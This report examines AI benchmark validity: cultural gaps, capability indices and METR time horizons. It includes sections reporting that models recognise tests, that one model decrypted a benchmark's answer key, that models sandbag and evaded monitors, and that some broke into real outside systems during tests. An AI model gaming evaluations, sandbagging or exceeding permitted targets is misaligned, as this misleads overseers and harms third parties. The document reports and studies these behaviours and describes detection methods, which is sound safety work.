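A test can also measure a company's safeguards. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passes some biology and cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on about 8% of the tasks in an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers toward Fable's score. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The second set may be right for a customer who wants to know what the product does, but it barely measures the underlying model's knowledge of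 biology, because Fable refused nearly all of Vals AI's biology questions.

### Uneven results across languages and cultures

A language test's general label can be misleading. In *BLEnD*, a study cited by Bengio and colleagues, 16 models available in 2024 correctly answered an average of 79% of questions about everyday American culture, but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. They averaged 69% for Spain, 51% for Iran, 42% for North Korea and 21% for northern Nigeria. A benchmark of "everyday knowledge" written only in the United States would have greatly overstated what these models knew about everyday life elsewhere.

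The American questions were in English and the Ethiopian ones in Amharic, so the comparison mixes knowledge of a culture with command of a language. Results for GPT-4.1 from Ousidhoum and colleagues help separate the two. All the figures are for the questions published in 2024.

| Questions | Format | GPT-4.1 score |
|---|---|---|
| United States, in English | Short answer | 80.2% |
| Ethiopia, in English | Short answer | 42.2% |
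| Ethiopia, in Amharic | Short answer | 35.4% |
| United States, in English | Multiple choice | 95.2% |
| Ethiopia, in English | Multiple choice | 77.2% |

The gap in short answers is 45 points, and 38 of those points remain when both sets of questions are in English. Most of this model's difficulty therefore seems to come from not knowing how people live in Ethiopia, with the language adding about 7 points. Some of those 7 points may come from grading errors, since Amharic words also take many forms. The gap shrinks to 18 points with multiple choice, partly because a model can recognise an answer it would not have produced and can guess right a quarter of the time. A reviewer could accurately report a gap of either 18 or 45 points, depending on the question format.

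Testing in English can raise or lower a model's score. Myung and colleagues found that models did better in the local language than in English when the local language had a lot of text online, and worse when it had little. GPT-4.1 follows this pattern, scoring 74.2% on questions about China when asked in Chinese and 68.8% when asked in English.

Scores are higher on exam questions. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists scores of 93.2%, 92.9% and 90.5% on three multilingual tests made largely of exam questions. These models are much newer than GPT-4.1, so part of the difference is real progress. But another part is probably that school and professional exams leave a large written record, while people rarely write down everyday habits such as what they usually eat for breakfast.

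Most languages don't appear in the tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. This gap matters for safety because, as the United Nations panel notes, models produce unsafe replies more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. The panel also cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages now have the social and digital foundations for inclusion in AI systems, so the shortage of tests partly reflects a lack of money and attention. Translating existing questions is cheap, but it keeps their cultural content, so a question about American school lunches still tests knowledge of American life. Myung and colleagues took the better approach of having native speakers from each place help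 write the questions and supply the answers.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Test questions often differ from real requests in that they are tidy and complete, come in standard formats, and have answers that someone could mark. Training data drawn from a large part of the web also contains a great deal about AI testing.

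In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of real use, including programming sessions and chats. They showed these records to each model and asked up to five questions about each one, such as whether the purpose was to get something done or to measure performance. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

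The researchers summarise each model's results as an AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen test record a higher score than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model had the highest AUROC in each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

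Measuring whether models can recognise a test has its own validity problems. Every model that judged the records found those written by Claude Opus 4.5 more like real use, so the result depends partly on which model's conversations the researchers collect. Nobody has ruled out that the models answer dishonestly. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so by itself.

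Other researchers look for signs of awareness that appear without prompting. They search a model's chain of thought, the working text it writes before answering, for remarks about being in a test. The rates vary enormously:

- Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, as Forkast reported.
- Anthropic describes the rate of such remarks in Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, as significantly higher than in earlier models.
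- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports an extremely low rate in its tests.

These figures come from different tests, so they don't show that one model is more aware of being tested than another. An extreme moral dilemma is easier to recognise as a test than a request to fix some code.

A model may also recognise a test without writing it down, as Anthropic says of Claude Mythos 5. Researchers look for this in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while it works. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, this method showed Claude Mythos Preview privately considering that it might be in a test.

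Researchers disagree about how much a model's ability to recognise tests distorts its capability scores. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on behaviour as mixed. It covers 2026 experiments in which Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted remarks about testing into the reasoning of open-weight models and found limited effect on benchmark behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, suggests one reason. Much of the apparent detection is a response to a benchmark's format, and a model can detect that a question is multiple choice without treating it differently.

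A model that recognises an ordinary test of mathematics or programming has good reason to do well, because developers reward right answers during training, so there is reason to expect little distortion in its score. Tests of propensity are more vulnerable, because a model may behave well only while it believes someone is watching. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes other work in which models were more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. That finding is reassuring about mathematics scores, but tests of dangerous capabilities fall between the two categories, because they measure an ability and a high score may lead the developer to restrict the model.

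A model's awareness that it is being tested can raise its capability score. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Coleman, 2026) describes two cases in which the model suspected that its question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, and found and decrypted the answers. This took skill, but of a different kind from what BrowseComp measures.

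Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real conversations. In one method, they remove the last reply and have the model write a new one. Evaluators with access to a model's internals can also suppress the activations associated with being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of how recognisable each test is beside the results. This takes little effort and would at least let readers see which scores to doubt.

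### Deliberate underperformance

A model that sandbags scores below its actual ability. It might do this because a person told it to, because its training encouraged it, or because it is trying to avoid consequences it expects from a high score. Researchers have demonstrated the first two much more often than the third.

One way to detect sandbagging comes from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains the principle. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will score at about chance, so someone who scores well below chance must know many of the right answers and be avoiding them. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, guessing gives about 50 right answers, with a standard deviation of √(198 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6. Guessing would produce 37 or fewer right answers about one time in forty.

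The method detects sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, only when it is clumsy. A model that aimed for 60% would look like a mediocre model. When researchers told small models to underperform, the models favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so their scores did not reveal the sandbagging.

Other researchers try to recover the hidden ability. To check their methods, they build "password-locked" models, which they train to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. They then test whether someone without the password can restore the performance. Further training can restore it, as can adding random noise to the model, which normally makes a model worse but may disrupt the underperformance first. Simple classifiers that read a model's activations can sometimes detect the deception, but *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural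 interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that they work differently from model to model and struggle with kinds of deception they were not trained on. A model that learned to underperform on its own might also hide its ability in a way that no password-locked model does.

Monitoring a model's reasoning text does not reliably reveal whether the model is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors and found that the model could underperform in tests without detection. The experiment shows that Astra can do this when pushed, not that it does so in normal testing. Still, it weakens any argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it scored low and its reasoning showed no sign of deliberate underperformance.

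### When models take real systems for simulated ones

In the summer of 2026, several models mistook real systems for part of a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The models saw evidence that the environment was real but discounted it and continued the task. Anthropic judged this reckless and misaligned, although it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their own models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

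Li and colleagues described in general terms how a model that believes it is in a simulation may behave badly because it expects no consequences. Training probably strengthens that belief, since most of the computer systems a model attacks in training and testing are artificial.

This error can raise or lower a capability score. A model that leaves the test environment may find help outside and score higher, or waste its budget on the wrong target and score lower. The break-ins are good evidence of ability because the systems belonged to outsiders who had not built them to be solvable, but they don't measure that ability well because nobody measured how often such attempts would fail.

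The incidents changed how developers judge and test their models. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures. OpenAI built a new test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards of the released product, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A score of zero may not reflect how a model behaves outside the test, particularly if the model often recognises tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

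## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Even a secret, well-graded test of a clearly defined ability eventually saturates, meaning that top scores become so high that the test no longer separates good models from better ones. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. To describe progress over a longer period, a reviewer has to combine several benchmarks, and the method of combining them affects how fast progress appears to be.

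### How tests wear out

The United Nations panel uses three benchmarks to illustrate the pace of progress. The best score on GPQA Diamond has risen from 36% to around 95% since 2023. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, and on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

Some of these figures are already old. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam for the model of that name, released in November 2026. That model could use tools during the test, and the panel's 45% may come from runs without them, so the two scores may not be directly comparable. The panel's FrontierMath figures cover the first three of the benchmark's four tiers. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored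 87% on those three tiers and 88% on the fourth, which is the hardest. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on the fourth tier.

Faulty questions also affected older FrontierMath scores. An audit by Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, which raised scores across the board but left the rankings much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The difference between a score from before the audit and one from after it therefore reflects the corrected questions as well as any improvement in the models.

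A model that scores 95% on GPQA Diamond has missed about ten questions. A far better model could score at most 5 points higher, barely more than the 4.3-point margin of error on the difference between two such scores, and some of those ten questions may have wrong answer keys. Scores can also hide large differences between models at the bottom of the range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much better.

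Test makers can widen a benchmark's useful range by varying the difficulty of its questions, but this makes it less precise. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a benchmark with 1,000 questions. If they are all about equally hard, the test detects small differences between models near that level and almost nothing elsewhere. If the difficulty varies widely, the test covers more models but has few questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

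### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A capability index combines models' scores on many benchmarks to place the models on a single scale. Epoch AI publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Google DeepMind funded the paper by Ho and colleagues and employs two of its five authors, though Epoch AI owns and runs the index.

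Ho and colleagues built their scale from 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the current number of benchmarks as 41. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests and others from benchmark makers or developers' reports. Small models have more missing scores because Epoch AI prioritizes frontier models, as it explained in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

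From these scores the method estimates one number for each model, its ability C, and two for each benchmark, its difficulty D and its slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them in one formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point.

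Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and test B is 4 units harder than test A. Four models take both tests, and each model is 2 units more able than the one before.

| Model's ability | Score on test A (difficulty 0) | Score on test B (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

On test A, the three equal steps in ability add 38 points, then 10, then less than 2, so from that test alone progress would seem to be running out. On test B, the same steps add 10 points, then 38, then 38 again, which looks like a breakthrough. Ability rose at a constant rate, so the uneven gains on both tests come from the shape of the curve relating ability to score.

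The table also shows how the index compares models that never took the same test. Suppose the first model took only test A, the last took only test B, and the second took both. The second model's 88% on test A puts it 2 units above that test, and its 12% on test B puts it 2 units below test B, so test B must be 4 units harder. The last model's 88% on test B puts it 2 units above test B and so 6 units above test A. The first model is level with test A, so the last model is 6 units better. Real scores never fit together this neatly, and the slopes are unknown too, so a computer looks for the values that best fit all the scores.

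The links are weakest for the newest tests. Few models do well on these tests at first, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where a large difference in difficulty barely changes the expected score. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the hardest benchmarks are probably too high for this reason.

Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. A steep test separates models of similar ability well, but it also saturates sooner.

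### Zero, units and error bars

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. So would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary choices. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, ratios between values are meaningless, and it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert a value into an expected score on each benchmark.

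Ho and colleagues found the single set of values with the smallest squared errors. The current index uses Bayesian statistics instead. It starts from a very wide range of possible abilities and difficulties and calculates how plausible each combination is given the scores. Epoch AI reports the average for each model and a 90% credible interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of the plausible values.

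The calculation gives each benchmark its own noise level, σ, and assumes less noise near 0% and 100%, where scores have less room to vary. If the expected score is μ, the standard deviation is 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)). With σ at 0.1, a score typically differs from the expected score by 10 points when μ is 50%, but by only about 4 when μ is 95%.

In the data Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5 and an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7), Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) all fall well inside that interval, so the index can't be used to tell which of the four is best. All four are clearly ahead of the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 126.2 with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch AI fixes their values, and every other interval is relative to them. The intervals don't account for problems the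 formula leaves out, such as leaked answers.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, uses the simpler method of averaging the scores from a chosen set of tests. Readers can easily check an average, and adding another model doesn't change the existing models' scores. In the example above, the four models would average 26%, 50%, 74% and 94% over the two tests, which is much closer to a straight line than the scores on either test alone. An average over tests of varied difficulty can therefore serve much of the index's purpose while models still have room to improve on the harder tests. A fifth model, another 2 units better, would average 99%, and the compiler would then have to replace test A with something harder. The new averages would not be comparable with the old ones unless the compiler retested the older models. The ECI can add a harder test without this retesting, provided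 that enough models have taken both the old and new tests.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The UN panel describes recent progress as rapid and, in some areas, accelerating. Single benchmarks are poor evidence on this, since constant progress can look like a speed-up or a slowdown depending on where the models are on the curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four longer-running measures:

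- the ECI itself;
- the time horizon, from the research organisation METR, which expresses ability as the length of task that a model can complete;
- an index that Epoch AI built from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks;
- a similar index built from results on WeirdML's second version.

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They tested each curve by fitting it to the earliest results, checking its predictions for the following six months, then adding one more result and repeating the process, which exposes curves that match past results but predict later ones badly.

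The first three measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Two separate straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact rate of growth.

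In its September 2026 update, which covers only the ECI, Epoch AI estimates a pace of 14 points a year for leading reasoning models and 6 for the leading models before them. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the two trend lines were almost 5 points apart. Closing that gap at the earlier pace would have taken about nine months.

The WeirdML index showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests the test conditions may explain this. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on working this way. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected.

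Agreement among three of the four measures is limited confirmation because the three overlap in what they test. The mathematics index and the ECI share some benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and the time horizon depends largely on software tasks, which are also prominent in the ECI. Epoch AI warns that all three lean towards mathematics and programming. Developers have deliberately worked on both, and computers can check the answers automatically, which makes it easy to reward models for correct answers during training. Progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

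The cause is also less certain than the labels suggest. Ho and colleagues had earlier looked for a single bend in the index and found one in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The pace rose then from 0.35 to 0.69 of their units a year, a factor of 1.95. Their method may date the bend too early if there was partly a sudden jump, but other changes could also have contributed. Epoch AI notes that, around the same time, developers were making heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and letting models compute for longer.

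The method that found this bend also raises many false alarms. Ho and colleagues tried it on simulated data in which progress never changed pace, and it reported a doubling 38% of the time on average. When the data did contain a doubling, the method usually detected it within two or three months. It could serve as an early warning, but a reviewer would want other evidence before announcing that AI progress had doubled in speed. The April 2026 analysis provides some, because it tests predictions against results not yet used to fit the curves.

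Still, a speed-up on mathematics and software tasks is hard to attribute to chance. Measuring its size is a separate problem, because progress can be called "twice as fast" only if a point on the index represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale.

### Does a point always mean the same amount?

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index's scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics reply that the index can rank models but can't measure how far apart they are.

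The mathematics supports the critics. If the slope in the formula is 1, and A stands for e^C and B for e^D, the expected score becomes A / (A + B). Both versions of the formula predict the same score for any given model and test, so no benchmark result could be evidence for one over the other. But the four models in the example, which had abilities of 0, 2, 4 and 6, now have abilities of about 1, 7, 55 and 403. Equal steps on the first scale become increases of about sevenfold on the second.

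When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Linear growth in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, so two reviewers could describe the same models as improving steadily or explosively, depending on which measure they used.

One defence of the first scale is that its units have a meaning, because each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. But that factor depends on the benchmark's slope. Ten points multiply the odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2 on WeirdML. Even if every benchmark had the same slope, the unit would describe success at answering questions, and nobody has shown that usefulness or intelligence rises in step with that.

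The index uses a logistic curve, as is conventional in educational testing, but other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. It also assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its difficulty and slope. If newer benchmarks follow a different curve, the scale could stretch at the top and make steady progress look faster. Many tests introduced since 2024 require long reasoning in mathematics and programming, so this distortion could have appeared at about the same time as the reasoning models. It might also affect the time horizon, which likewise relies on harder tasks to measure newer models.

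Ho and colleagues used the index to predict time horizons, and it accounted for 85% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale). The median was 62% among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to try this. The index evidently captures something that carries over to a different kind of test. But a good correlation doesn't show that the units are equal, since the prediction works only after a logarithm has changed the spacing of one of the scales.

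Many useful comparisons need only the order of the models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 149.2. GPT-5 was the first model to reach that level, in August 2025, so DeepSeek V4-Pro is about eight and a half months behind the frontier. The gap is about five months if its true score is at the top of its interval, and more than ten if it is at the bottom. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change these gaps in months, because the models would stay in the same order.

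The same approach gives some support for a break in 2024. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6 that September. No non-reasoning model exceeded that until GPT-4.5 in February 2025, by which time o1 had reached 142.7. Only the second of these gaps is larger than the margin of error. Reasoning models moved ahead of the rest however the scale is spaced, but the index can measure how much they changed the pace of progress only in its own units.

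### One number for uneven abilities

A single number works best if each model is equally good at everything, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge isn't the case. To see how much this matters, they compared the scores their formula predicts with the real ones. The formula accounted for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25.

Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A separate statistical analysis of nearly the same data found that two numbers explain most of the differences in benchmark scores. One resembles the index. The other, which its discoverer named "Claudiness", is higher for models that are strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics.

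Epoch AI partly addresses this by publishing separate scores for particular fields. The method, described in its *Domain-specific ECI*, keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the main index and recalculates each model's ability using only the benchmarks from one field, such as mathematics. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as a typical model with an overall score of 160, but less well in other fields. Epoch AI adds 34 more benchmarks for cybersecurity, which the main index barely covers.

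These scores show which models are unusually strong in a field, but not which field is advancing fastest. Epoch AI gives the two anchor models the same fixed values in every field, which makes all fields appear to advance at the same overall pace. This limitation matters because the main doubt about the 2024 speed-up is whether it extends beyond mathematics and programming.

People fit on a single scale even less well than specialised models do. ARC-AGI's puzzles are easier than GPQA's science questions for most adults but have been harder for many models. No single ranking of the two tests by difficulty fits both groups, so the position of "human level" on the index would depend heavily on which tests the people took.

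The single number is a reasonable summary for its intended purpose. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so an overall score loses less information than it would if their improvements were less uniform. The index is better suited to describing three years of progress at the frontier than to choosing a model for one job, where tests of that job are more useful to a buyer.

### The choice of benchmarks

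An index reflects only the tests that go into it. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Ho and colleagues say the original set probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. Anthropic's internal version adds hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, and its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

How questions are grouped into benchmarks can also affect the result. The original method treats each benchmark's average as one data point, so splitting a test into two similar halves would nearly double its influence, even with the same questions. Ho and colleagues would prefer to work from answers to individual questions, but many benchmarks don't publish them.

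Combining benchmarks does not remove their faults, such as leaked questions and scores inflated by training towards popular tests. To guard against developers publishing only their best results, Epoch AI runs tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which report poor results as well as good ones.

The index also reduces the problem of saturation without eliminating it. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range are weak evidence of ability. A model that scored above 90% on everything would get no rating. The index therefore depends on a steady supply of harder benchmarks. These are easiest to write in subjects where a computer can check the answers, so mathematics and programming will probably continue to have a large influence on the top of the scale.

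## Measuring AI by how long a task takes people

A point on the Epoch Capabilities Index means little to anyone who doesn't know the index. METR instead describes models in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR predicts that a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours will succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

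According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, METR's graph of time horizons is a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl used the graph in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) to explain why they were updating that report between editions. The 50% horizon of the best systems had risen from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August.

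### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by assembling tasks that range from very easy to very hard. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or two. One that takes about eight hours is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

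Repetition alone doesn't make a task long. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

Next, METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the models. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one slow attempt less influence than the ordinary average would. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes.

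METR then tests the model. Staff first try out scaffolds and settings on a small set of development tasks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate test set, up to a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and look for runs that failed only because the token budget was too small. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

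Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a person takes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number α is higher for more able models, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Epoch AI uses the same S-shaped curve, but here the logarithm of human time is the measure of difficulty. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the values of t at which the curve crosses those success rates.

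Many of the tasks are similar, so a model that can do one can often do others like it. METR therefore reduces the weight of large families of tasks. A family of nine similar tasks counts as three, the square root of nine.

### A worked example

The second *International AI Safety Report* estimates that the best models of 2025 succeed 50% of the time on tasks that take people about two hours, and 80% of the time on tasks that take 25 minutes. These two points determine the curve. The natural logarithm of the odds of success is 0 at 50% (even odds) and 1.39 at 80% (four to one). Two hours is 2.26 doublings of 25 minutes, so β is 1.39 / 2.26, or about 0.61. Each doubling of the task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by nearly half.

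| Time a skilled person takes | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The success rate of a model with a two-hour horizon therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer. The model fails one in five tasks that take people 25 minutes and still completes almost a quarter of those that take a full working day.

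The rounding slightly affects the result. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's original estimates of GPT-5's 50% and 80% time horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. With these values, β is about 0.56 and the predicted success rate on an eight-hour task is 26%.

If the curve were accurate at its far end, the same model would have a 99% time horizon of about 40 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

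As with any benchmark score, a 50% success rate could mean that a model succeeds on half its attempts at every task or on every attempt at half the tasks. Actual results fall between the two. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated runs on a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time. That would happen only about 60% of the time if the odds of success depended solely on how long a task takes people, so tasks of equal length can evidently differ a lot in difficulty for a model.

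The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is also easy to mistake for the time a model spends working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go.

### Choosing between 50% and 80%

The choice of success rate can change how much a new model appears to improve on an earlier one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. Its 50% horizon was twice that of GPT-5, released a few months earlier, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer.

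Part of that contrast may be noise. METR's usual method estimates a separate β for each model, and its estimate for Opus 4.5 was only about 0.4, which makes a very flat curve. Alexander Barry, in work for METR, tried giving all models the same β. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that this version better predicts results on unseen tasks by nearly every measure they used. With a shared β, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every model, so both horizons rank models in the same order. METR reports that the long-term trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, which also suggests that a divergence in one model deserves little weight.

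### Does each doubling mean the same?

Doubling the time a task takes people does not necessarily make it harder for AI by the same amount each time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models by replacing the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rises. A model that goes from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both have improved tenfold on METR's graph.

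The flexible curve predicted unseen results better than the straight line, mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. It moved some of those models' estimates outside METR's 95% intervals. Today's frontier models have much longer horizons, so the correction matters more for the history of the trend than for its latest points. However, the relationship may not stay straight for tasks longer than those in the data. Critics of Epoch AI's index object that its units may not be equal. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, extends this objection to every existing measure of AI capability.

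### Time Horizon 1.1

On the original tasks, the leading models' horizon grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or a model could easily cheat. This raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

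METR re-estimated 14 models. The table gives some of the results in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

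The models had not changed, and METR's checks showed that its move to different testing software explained little of the difference. Because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose, the trend since 2023 became steeper, and the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The measured doubling time therefore depends partly on the choice of tasks, which can change it by about a month.

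### A model that outgrows the tasks

To locate the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that a model usually completes and others that it usually fails. When a model starts to complete the hardest tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops. At that stage, scores on an ordinary benchmark bunch near 100%, while a time horizon keeps rising but with a far larger margin of error.

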